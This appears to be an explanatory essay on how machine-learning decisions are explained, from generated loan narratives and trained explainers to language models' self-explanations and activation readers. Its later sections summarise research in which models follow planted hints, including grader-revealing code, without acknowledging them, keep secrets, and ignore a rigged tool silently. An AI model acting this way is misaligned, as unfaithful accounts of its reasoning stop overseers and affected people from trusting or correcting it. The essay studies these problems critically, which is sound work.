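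In one of OCBC's published narratives, the language model wrote that "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and suggested that someone may be exploiting established accounts. The customer's age is the most influential input overall to the model being explained, so the 32 years may well be the customer's age rather than an account's. An analyst who believed the sentence would be investigating a theory that the language model had added.

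A lender that wants context could keep a list of approved background statements, each with its evidence, and let the language model choose only from those. NEURON partly does this with its list of clinical thresholds, although its language model still added outside information. The letter should also make clear which statements describe the model and which are general background. NEURON gives each source its own section but then merges them in a closing summary, where a doctor can't easily tell a reason for the prediction from a fact in the notes.

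### Reasons chosen without the calculation

Some developers skip the attributions and let the language model choose the reasons as well as the words. Cao, Dombe and colleagues (2026) studied this at Walmart in *Beyond Ranking Accuracy*. They gave language models 28 facts about a shopper and a grocery item, such as how often the shopper bought it and when they last did. Each language model had to name the three facts that best indicated whether the shopper would buy the item again, and explain them in a sentence or two. The researchers did not give the language models the Shapley values or scores of the models they had trained to rank items.

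The explanations stated facts accurately, with 99.6% of the numbers in 3,599 explanations matching the data. To find out whether the chosen facts mattered, the researchers replaced them with typical values and measured how much worse the trained models ranked the items. The language models did not reliably pick the facts that the trained models used. In one set of grocery data, replacing GPT-4o's choices worsened the rankings about as much as replacing the facts with the largest Shapley values. In another, replacing GPT-4o's choices made one trained model's rankings slightly better, while replacing the facts with the largest Shapley values made them clearly worse. Each test covered only 100 customers, so small differences may be due to chance.

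A language model given only a refused applicant's application and the 60% estimate might name her late payments first, because lenders often worry about them. Even if every fact in the letter were correct, this would be a serious fault, because her credit use contributed almost twice as much to the estimate. The lender would discover the error only by calculating the contributions, and then it wouldn't need the language model to choose which reason to put first.

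Cao and colleagues therefore favour using language models to put evidence into words after a separate test has shown that the evidence matters. They say they have not shown that this works better than templates when the evidence is already well organised. The loan model has four familiar inputs, so a lender may gain little from using a generated narrative instead of fixed sentences. The case for a language model is stronger at OCBC, where analysts need the inputs translated before they can use them and a trained person reviews every alert.

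## Training a model on explanations written by people

A lender with years of refusal notes written by its loan officers could train a model to write similar notes about new applicants, instead of using calculated contributions. Lipton proposes this kind of second model to put the first model's decisions into words. He compares it to photo captioning, where a network trained to recognise objects passes its internal description of a photograph to another network, which writes the caption.

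### What the training rewards

To train an explainer, developers need many past cases, each with the model's inputs or internal state, the decision, and a person's explanation. The explainer predicts the explanation one word at a time, and training adjusts it to make the person's actual words as probable as possible. For each case, it maximises:

log P(explanation | state, decision) = Σ log P(next word | earlier words, state, decision)

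Suppose that when officers refused applicants like the one in the loan example, they gave late payments as the reason in 70% of their notes, high credit use in 20% and a short credit history in 10%. The explainer would score best by giving the three reasons those same probabilities. It would therefore usually give late payments as the reason, although credit use contributed almost twice as much to the loan model's estimate.

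The formula uses the state and the decision only to predict what a person would write, so it doesn't measure why the loan model refused anyone. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg use this kind of explainer as their example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness. They add that nobody can write faithful examples to train it on, for the same reason that nobody can recognise a faithful explanation just by reading it.

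### Two loan models, one sentence

Suppose the lender replaces its loan model with another that also puts the refused applicant's risk at 60%, but for different reasons:

| Input | Contribution in the original model | Contribution in the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Credit use | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Late payments | +0.8 | 0 |
| Credit history | +0.5 | +2.3 |
| Income | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total | +2.4 | +2.4 |

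The explainer receives the same application and the same refusal in both cases, so it writes the same sentence: "We refused you because you have paid late twice." This is incomplete but partly true for the original model, and false for the new one, which would still have estimated 60% if the applicant had never paid late. A credit history of just under six years would have got her the loan, but the explanation doesn't mention her credit history.

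The problem would remain even if the explainer were given the loan model's internal state. The two models' states would differ, but the explainer would be trained on the same officers' notes for both, so it would learn to write the same sentence for either state.

The notes also don't cover the model's own mistakes, which are often the predictions that most need explaining. If the new model refuses someone whom every officer would have approved, no officer has written a reason for that refusal. Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026) describe the same difficulty with chest X-rays in *WeNLEX*. Developers would need human explanations for every combination of right and wrong predictions, and these combinations differ from one model to the next.

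### Explainers for games and photographs

*Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* (Krening, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that learned to play Mario Bros. from the explanations of five people. Lipton used a game-playing system by Krening and colleagues as an example of a separate explainer, but the paper's program learned from explanations rather than producing them. None of the five people gave a number for distance or speed, although the program chose its moves from exact positions. Almost no one explained how to deal with steps, apparently because it seemed too obvious. An explainer trained on such sentences would leave out the same things.

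Two of the same researchers, Brent Harrison and Mark Riedl, helped build a system that does fit Lipton's description, reported in *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017). The team recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river, and collected 225 moves with explanations. They used these to write a grammar, a set of rules that could generate a similar sentence for any move. They then trained a network to produce the sentence from the move and the state of the game before and after it. Its sentences matched the right rule in 69% to 80% of test cases, depending on the map, compared with 17% to 20% for always choosing the most common rule.

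This score measures agreement with the grammar, and therefore with how the 12 players talked. The network received no information about how the game-playing program had compared its options. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that rationalisations "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process". They wanted explanations that non-experts could follow in real time, and suggest adding other methods where accuracy matters more.

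In a second experiment, 53 people watched three robots make identical moves. One gave rationalisations, one announced each move ("I will move right"), and one displayed numerical values for its options. Participants were most satisfied with the rationalising robot and least satisfied with the one that displayed numbers, although only the numbers came from calculating which move to make. One participant felt able to "get into" the rationalising robot's mind, but its rationalisations were modelled on human players, so they showed how a person might have thought about the move.

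A follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), gave the explainer more information, including the number of lives left. In one version, the explainer received the same view of the game as the program it was explaining. This helps keep it from citing a car outside that view, but it may still cite a car that did not affect the program's decision.

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) changed the training objective. Their explainer took in a photograph of a bird and the species that an image classifier had predicted. They trained it on examples from a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph came with five sentences that people had written to describe the bird rather than to explain its classification. A model trained only to imitate such sentences might write that a western grebe is a large bird with a white neck and a black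 back, which is also true of a Laysan albatross.

Hendricks and colleagues therefore added a reward for wording specific to the species. Another network read only the generated sentence and tried to name the bird, and the reward was the probability it gave to the right species. Training minimised:

loss for failing to match the human sentence − λ × P(correct species | generated sentence)

The constant λ sets how much the reward counts. The reward favours details such as the grebe's red eye, which make the sentence more useful to a birdwatcher. It favours them because they distinguish the species, whether or not the classifier used them. If the classifier recognised grebes by the water around them, the sentence would still mention the red eye. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their sentences "justification" explanations, as opposed to "introspection" explanations, which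 describe how the model reached its output.

Two experienced birdwatchers ranked sentences from five versions of the system for 91 photographs, with 1 as the best rank. The full system's average rank was 2.78. A version without access to the photograph, which produced the same sentence for every bird of a species, averaged 2.92. So experts can rank a sentence almost as highly when it doesn't depend on the photograph. The predicted species could also distort the description. When the researchers gave the explainer the label "painted bunting" for a cliff swallow, its description included colours that were not in the photograph.

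*Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) added a critic, a model that checks whether each phrase, such as "red eye", matches the image. This catches false descriptions, but an accurate description may still mention something that had no effect on the classification.

### Training the decision and the words together

Developers can also train the prediction and the words together, so that both depend on the same internal numbers. An early example is the recommender that McAuley and Leskovec presented in *Hidden Factors and Hidden Topics* (2013). It predicts how a user would rate a product:

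predicted rating = overall level + user's tendency + product's tendency + Σ (user's preference k × product's factor k)

The factors are properties that the model learns from past ratings, and they have no names. McAuley and Leskovec gave them words by tying each factor to a topic, a group of words that tend to appear together in reviews:

share of topic k in a product's reviews = exp(κ × factor k) / Σ exp(κ × factor j)

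The sum covers all the factors, and κ controls how strongly reviews concentrate on the largest one. If a beer scores 2, 0 and −1 on three factors and κ is 1, the model predicts that about 84%, 11% and 4% of the words in the beer's reviews will come from the matching topics. Training fits the same factors to both ratings and reviews, by reducing the error in predicted ratings and making the actual reviews more probable. The method cut the squared error of predicted ratings by 5–10% compared with leading earlier models.

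The system can then explain a recommendation with the most typical words of the topics that match the user's preferences. These words are tied to the prediction much more closely than the Frogger sentences, because changing a factor changes both the predicted rating and the expected topics. But someone still has to interpret a list of words, and Lipton notes that this practice has itself attracted scrutiny. The formula can also miss that a user would like the beer for lacking something, because its reviewers rarely mention what it lacks. If a user's preference for the third factor is −2, the beer's score of −1 adds 2 to the predicted rating, although that topic makes up only 4% of the reviews.

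Joint training can also produce full sentences. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, used a standard set of 570,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers highlighted the words that mattered and wrote an explanation. One worker explained that a man leaning over a pickup truck must be touching it. The researchers then trained one network on both tasks:

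total loss = α × loss on labels + (1 − α) × loss on explanations

Adding explanations barely reduced the network's accuracy. With α at 0.6, it labeled 83.96% of test pairs correctly, compared with 84.01% for the same design without explanations.

However, sharing a network does not make the explanations faithful. Some words in the second sentence can reveal the label, such as "nobody", which appears mostly in contradictions. When Camburu and colleagues trained networks on the second sentence alone, the networks got 66% of labels right but only about 7% of explanations. A network given both sentences could still base its label on the word "nobody" and then write an explanation comparing the two sentences, as a worker would. Training would reward that explanation and penalise an accurate one about "nobody", because no worker wrote anything like it.

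### Explaining before or after the decision

The joint network chose a label and then explained it. Camburu and colleagues also tried the opposite order, in which one network wrote an explanation from the two sentences and another chose the label from that explanation alone.

| Design | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Predict, then explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain, then predict | 81.59% | 49.8% |
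| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Attention is a mechanism that lets the explainer refer back to individual words as it writes. The researchers judged the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand and counted one as correct if it made a valid argument about the sentences, so the figures don't measure faithfulness. The designs also differed in more than their order, because the researchers selected the first for its accuracy on labels and the other two for the quality of their explanations.

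If a model explains its prediction only after making it, the explanation may not describe what caused the prediction, since the label would be the same without it. Writing the explanation first makes the label depend on it, because the network that chooses the label receives only the explanation as input. In this experiment, explaining first lowered accuracy by a little over two percentage points.

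A lender using this order might have one model summarise the application as "She uses most of her credit and has paid late twice", and another decide using only that sentence. An applicant who read the sentence would know everything the deciding model had seen. But the summary might describe both 70% and 85% credit use as "most of her credit", so the decision would probably be less accurate.

The applicant would still not know why the summary left out her above-average income. The choice of facts may already have determined the outcome, and that choice is as hard to explain as any other output of a neural network.

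The wording of an explanation can also give away the label. A network that saw only the workers' explanations identified the right label 96.83% of the time, even though some explanations fit more than one label. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person", which could explain either an implication or a contradiction, depending on the sentences. Much of the network's accuracy probably comes from the explanations' content, but workers also tended to use particular phrases for particular labels, such as "just because" and "doesn't mean" when neither relation held. The researchers replaced the most formulaic explanations, about 11% of the total, but subtler habits may have remained. If the deciding network relies on phrasing, the explainer's wording has in effect already determined the label.

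### Radiology reports as training data

General language models have since replaced most purpose-built explainers because they can give reasons on request without training on a special set of explanations. Developers still train on human explanations where specialists write them as part of their work. Radiologists, for example, might report that a shadow in the lung suggests pneumonia. Rio-Torto and colleagues used a data set of about 38,000 pairs, each made up of a chest X-ray and an explanation that software extracted from such a report.

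*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a model that learns to imitate radiologists' step-by-step reasoning and is then rewarded for identifying the right abnormalities. In a study with expert radiologists, seeing the full reasoning increased their confidence and helped them finish reports sooner. But the reward depends on the list of abnormalities, so reasoning that had no effect on the list could receive the same reward. *Reason Like a Radiologist* (2025) adds rewards for linking findings to the right part of the image. A doctor can then check whether the finding is there, but not whether it led to the model's conclusion.

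Some developers therefore add a separate calculation to show what an answer is based on. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that drafts radiology reports, acknowledges that such models tend to give fluent answers without showing the basis for them. The developers use the model's internal signals to mark the image regions behind each answer, but describe this as exploratory and not yet validated.

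### Rewarding faithfulness

Rio-Torto and colleagues tried to build faithfulness into the training. Their explainer learns its style from as few as five human explanations per diagnosis. A second network turns each generated explanation back into an X-ray image, and the original classifier is run on that image. Training rewards the explainer if the classifier responds to this image much as it did to the real X-ray and gives the same diagnosis. An explanation that leaves out what the classifier responded to should score badly.

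The results are mixed. The researchers scored how well the explanations matched the signs of disease that the classifier had detected. The two additions raised this score from 7.6 to 9.4, but an explainer trained on all the human explanations scored 10.4. The researchers also covered the part of the X-ray that each explanation referred to. This changed the classifier's diagnosis 91% of the time for the new explainer and 98% of the time for the one trained on all the human explanations. Training the classifier and the new explainer together raised the new explainer's score to 10.6 and the rate of changed diagnoses to 96%. These comparisons involve different versions of the classifier, so small differences mean little. The study is better evidence that an explainer can manage with very few human examples than that the new objective makes it more faithful.

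*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the human explanations with automatically generated ones. A feature attribution method finds the word that most influenced a language model's answer, a template turns that word into an explanation, and the language model trains on these explanations. The lender could train an explainer on its own reason codes in the same way, but the explainer would also learn any errors in the attributions.

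Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, reward faithfulness more directly. They ask a language model a question, add a word or a hint, and ask again. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to choose whether Jordan wants to help or to take credit. They then add the word "secretly". The model earns the reward only if its explanation mentions the word when adding it changed the answer, and leaves it out when it didn't. Some of the questions come from e-SNLI, but the reward does not depend on the crowd workers' explanations.

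Before training, there was almost no correlation between whether an addition changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Afterwards, the correlation for added words was 0.54 in one small language model and 0.40 in another. For hints such as a teacher's opinion, it was 0.66 and 0.61. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but hardly at all to new kinds of additions. One model trained on added words reached only 0.18 on hints, and the other did not improve on them. The researchers decided which additions mattered by testing each model before training, so some of the improvement may come from changes in the models' answers rather than from more honest explanations.

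This reward would need adjusting for loans because it counts only changes that reverse a decision. In the original loan model, removing both late payments would not have got the applicant approved. The reward would therefore favour a letter that omitted the late payments, even though American law might require the lender to mention them.

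## Asking a language model for its own reasons

A lender could also let a language model decide on the application. The model reads the refused applicant's four figures and answers "refuse". It has billions of weights, but none is specific to credit use or income, so the lender can't read from them how much each figure contributed. Unlike the loan model, it can respond when someone asks why.

A self-explanation is a language model's own statement of why it gave an answer. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) lists models that produce both a prediction and an explanation among the emerging approaches to interpretability. It also warns that researchers who took faithfulness for granted with earlier methods could easily do so again.

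### Before the answer and after it

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and what it has already written affects what comes next. If it writes out its reasoning before the answer, that reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, can help determine the answer. It can show intermediate steps, such as "She has little credit left, so one unexpected bill could make her miss a payment." But it may not show why the model wrote those words rather than others.

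A model's answer does not always depend on the reasoning steps it writes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task.

Training also affects the reasoning a model writes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that when a user prompts an ordinary language model to think aloud, the reasoning has been under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output. The paper contrasts this with reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering. The contrast weakens if training also rewards reasoning for how it looks. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally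 did this in about 8% of the training episodes for its model Claude Mythos Preview.

Users often see only a summary of the reasoning, which at best shows what the reasoning contained. Suppose the applicant's file includes a remark from the branch manager, "Looks risky to me", and the model's reasoning gives weight to it. A summary that mentions only her credit use would mislead the reader even if the reasoning was accurate. Young's results suggest that the text users read can leave out much of what was in the reasoning. In cases where a hint had changed the answer, a keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only about 28.6% of the final answers.

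An explanation that the lender requests after the decision is post-hoc. The model rereads the application along with its own answer and writes an explanation that fits both. It can still draw on internal calculations from its first reading, so an accurate report is possible. But it could explain another model's refusal just as fluently.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested models' explanations by inserting reasons into their reasoning before they answered. One inserted note told the model to leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. Such notes changed the answers, but the models did not disclose their influence. Someone who relied on the later explanation would have missed a cause that was visible in the reasoning.

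*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that asking for an explanation along with the decision can make a model's predictions less accurate. The lender might then get an explanation of a decision that the model would not have made without the request.

### Experiments with planted cues

Researchers usually cannot look up the true reasons for a language model's answer, so they can test its explanation by adding a cue to the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using difficult reasoning tasks. In some prompts, the right answer to every worked example was in the same position. In others, the prompt attributed an answer to a supposed expert. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them.

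Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one option. If the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. There were six kinds of hint:

- the user's own opinion
- an earlier answer from the model itself
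- a visual mark beside one option
- an answer in the question's metadata
- code that revealed how a program would grade the answer
- an answer that the prompt described as obtained without authorisation

Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space does not seem to explain the omissions. When Chen and colleagues trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting hints, the models used the hints more often but mentioned them under 2% of the time.

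Young then repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for those based on the model's earlier answer. These figures are approximate, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

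*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) used cues closer to those a model would meet in actual use. In one scenario, a user wants help with a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also receives evidence of the user's politics, either in the user's message or in the output of a tool such as an email search. The evidence either states the user's preference directly or is raw material from which the model has to infer it. The researchers counted only reasoning that stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not reasoning that just mentioned it.

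They tested 15 open-weight models, including several released in 2026. All 15 stated the decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Among all cases with a cue, every model more often followed the cue without stating the decision in its reasoning when the cue came through a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between tool and message by no more than 7 points.

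These results matter for the lender because the branch manager's remark would probably also reach the model in a file that a tool had retrieved. The model's reasoning would then be less likely to show the remark's influence than if an officer had typed it into the prompt.

### What an unmentioned cue proves

If adding a cue reliably changes a model's answers, reasoning that leaves out the cue is incomplete. A lender that made a similar omission could break the law, since Regulation B requires a refusal notice to include every principal reason. If the applicant would have got the loan without the manager's remark, a letter that mentions only her credit use and late payments is inadequate, even if what it says about them is accurate.

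But an omission does not prove that the rest of the reasoning is false. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these experiments count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A language model's calculations happen in many parts of its network at once, so a few sentences must leave most of them out. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the planted-cue test passed other tests of faithfulness. The models also mentioned the cue much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings, when the researchers allowed them more computation.

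A cue can also change a model's written reasoning without being mentioned in it. Zaman and Srivastava asked a model whether a coin could cross a sea of mercury. A hint from a professor changed the model's argument, which never mentioned the professor. A reader could check the argument's claims about mercury, but could not tell why the model made them.

A model that omits a hint from its final answer is not necessarily concealing the hint's influence. Young infers that models recognise this influence and suppress it, because they acknowledge hints in their reasoning but leave them out of their final answers. This could also happen simply because final answers are shorter and omit most of the reasoning.

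A single case is even weaker evidence. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that the same model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so some switches to the hinted answer would have happened without the hint. To check whether the manager's remark affected the decision, the lender would have to run the application several times with the remark and several times without it.

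How often a model mentions a cue also depends on the kind of cue. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A low rate for one kind of cue is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would mention another, such as an applicant's late payments.

### Reasons that researchers trained in

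Planted cues can show whether a model mentions one influence, but not whether it can report how much each influence counted. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested the latter by training preferences into two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and then asking the models to report them.

The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats described by five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute received a random weight between −100 and 100, and Macbeth always preferred the flat with the higher total:

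score = Σ (weight of attribute × value of attribute)

The models trained on 50 choices by each decision-maker but never saw the weights. The researchers then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights they were actually using. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models could not work out the answers from their earlier choices, which were not in the conversation. They also could not guess from common sense, since Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

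Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. They then tested the models on 100 new kinds of choice for which they had not trained any preferences into them, so the models used the weights they already had. The table gives the correlation between reported and actual weights.

| Weights that the model reported | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
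|---|---|---|
| Trained-in weights, before training in reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained-in weights, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's existing weights, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model's existing weights, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models, which had never seen the choices, scored only 0.10 and −0.01 when reporting the trained-in weights, so the trained models' reports were not lucky guesses. After training, the models' scores came close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes.

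The reports accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the weights where the correlation was 0.54, and about 55% where it was 0.74. A lender that relied on such a report could easily give an applicant the reasons for a decision in the wrong order of importance. The results for existing weights are harder to interpret than those for random ones, because a model can partly guess existing weights from what people usually like.

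The models' reports may not have come from introspection, and Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that they did. Training a model to prefer low ceilings may also have trained it to report that preference. For a refused applicant, the accuracy of the report matters more than how the model produced it. But the mechanism affects how far the result generalises, and the researchers tested only choices between options with listed attributes.

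### Translating activations into sentences

Another approach is to examine the model's internal computation instead of relying on its own account. As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, which later layers use to calculate the next word. If researchers could translate these numbers into sentences, they might find a reason that the model never wrote down.

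In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations. They inserted the activations into the prompt in place of ordinary words and added a question, such as whether the original text was positive. The training set had about a million examples, and the researchers knew the right answers because they had the text each activation came from.

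Researchers tested these translators on models that others had trained to keep a secret. In one test, each model gave hints about a word, such as "moon", but never stated it. The translator named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of inspecting a model's internals.

The secret word appeared nowhere in the text. This matters because activations also carry a lot of information about what the model has just read. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that a translator can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, for some tasks in earlier studies, the translations revealed nothing beyond what was in the original text. If a translator reported "high credit use" for the refused applicant, it might only be repeating her application.

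#### Training without known answers

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that needs no questions or known answers. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short description. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

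loss = average of ‖activation − reconstruction from the description‖²

The verbalizer receives a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original activation. This reward doesn't require the description to be readable, so the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries of the text that produced each activation, then penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. The trained systems recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations, compared with a baseline that always guesses the average activation.

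The researchers check the descriptions by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation suggested that it planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor then turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between the two to the model's activation. The model's rhyme changed to match the edit about half the time.

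Researchers also compare descriptions with other evidence. In one test, a user asked the model to solve a sum with a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and used that instead of the tool's result, which the user could not have learned from the reply. A separate method of tracing the calculation supported this.

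Anthropic's researchers think the verbalizer has an advantage over asking the model a follow-up question. A model answering a follow-up can draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, and its answer may not be honest. The verbalizer receives one activation from the moment of interest, so it has less opportunity to invent an explanation afterwards.

#### How the translator can invent

Even so, the verbalizer invents details. One description of a text about Korean historical records included a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly the same throughout training. General themes were more often right than details, and true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but claims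 about what the model was planning or suspected can't be checked this way.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object to the training goal. A successful reconstruction shows that the description contained enough information to identify the activation, but not that the description was correct. Similarly, "the file with the coffee stain" could identify one loan application among a thousand without explaining why the lender refused it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites similar evidence from Chalnev, who had independently developed much the same method. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but simple classifiers extracted facts from the same activations more accurately.

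The editing experiments partly answer this objection, since they show that the activation being described affects the output. Šekrst and Geld accept that, but point out that what the activation means is still uncertain. An activation described as "the model's belief that this is a test" might only represent that the prompt looks artificial, and most edits would have the same effect in either case.

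Changes to training can reduce invented claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, rewarded descriptions for capturing the whole range of activations that would fit them, rather than a single activation, and reported that this curbed the growth of invented claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used another language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones during a short final stage of training, and checkable claims became substantially more accurate. Applying the same reward throughout training had made the descriptions vague and full of hedges.

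Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions reveal that a hint had misled the model. They marked the right option in 30 questions and a wrong one in the next. If the model got that last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and ran it again to see whether the mark had caused the error. Another language model then tried to determine this from the description alone. Its performance improved early in training but not afterwards, and the changes that helped with most other tests did not help here.

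They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods of reading activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour. This is a serious limitation for a refused applicant, who wants to know what would have got her the loan. To find out, the lender would do better to change her figures and run the model again.

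### Is written reasoning an explanation?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that written reasoning can mislead and is "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". Their strongest argument is that the written reasoning is not the same as the calculation that produces the answer. Tests with planted cues show that an influence can change the answer without appearing in the text, and a reader cannot tell when this has happened.

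Researchers can also identify a step in a model's reasoning without any written account of it. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This predicted effect is evidence that the model used the step, and a sentence such as "Dallas is in Texas" doesn't provide that kind of evidence.

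By this standard, the case against written reasoning would fail if such interventions regularly confirmed models' written steps and influences that changed an answer regularly appeared in the text. A few accurate examples would not be enough, because the case Barez and colleagues make does not depend on written reasoning always being wrong.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) make the best case for the other side in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They also doubt that planted cues can remain a good test, because better models are less likely to follow them. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledges that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Gema and colleagues' results suggest that the worry about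 planted cues is premature for open-weight models, whose answers still often followed the user's supposed preferences.

Mayne and colleagues asked 18 models to make yes-or-no decisions about real records, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave, and to explain each one. Five other language models then predicted the decision on a similar record, which differed in at most two features. They did this with and without the explanation, and the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement it provided:

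gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose someone could correctly predict 80 of the lender's 100 decisions without explanations and 86 with them. The explanations would have corrected 6 of the 20 errors, a gain of 30%. In the experiment, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, and the result held when the predictors received the models' reasoning instead of the explanations the models write for users.

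Explanations by other models that had made the same decision helped less than the model's own, even when those models were more capable. This suggests that the model's own explanations contain something that an outsider could not have guessed from the record and the answer.

An explanation can help with prediction by naming something that only accompanies the real cause, as housing did in the example based on Zerilli's argument. The design partly protects against this because the paired records differ in only one or two features, so an explanation that named the wrong feature would often lead to a wrong prediction.

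Mayne and colleagues' claim would fail if explanations produced no gain, or a loss, on a fair choice of similar cases. The further claim that models draw on knowledge of themselves would fail if explanations from other models helped just as much. Zaman and Srivastava's defence would be weakened if reasoning that omitted a cue usually failed the other tests of faithfulness too, or if the model left the cue out of the text however much computation it used.

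Mayne and colleagues' results show that self-explanations can be informative, but not that any particular one is true. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, chose to let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. The explanation given to a refused applicant could be just as misleading, and she could not tell from its wording.

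## Testing whether the stated reasons match the model

Anyone who can run the model can test an explanation of its decisions. The procedure needs only the text and the model, so it works equally well for a template, a generated narrative or a language model's account of its own decision. Suppose the refused applicant receives this sentence:

> We refused you because of your high credit use and low income.

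### From a sentence to claims

An auditor first breaks the text into claims that a calculation could disprove. As in the narrative checks described earlier, these include each input's direction and rank. The auditor also records what the text compares the input with and any threshold it gives, such as "below 43%".

| | Credit use | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Raised the estimate | Raised the estimate |
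| Rank | 1st | 2nd |
| Compared with | Not stated | Not stated |
| Threshold | None | None |

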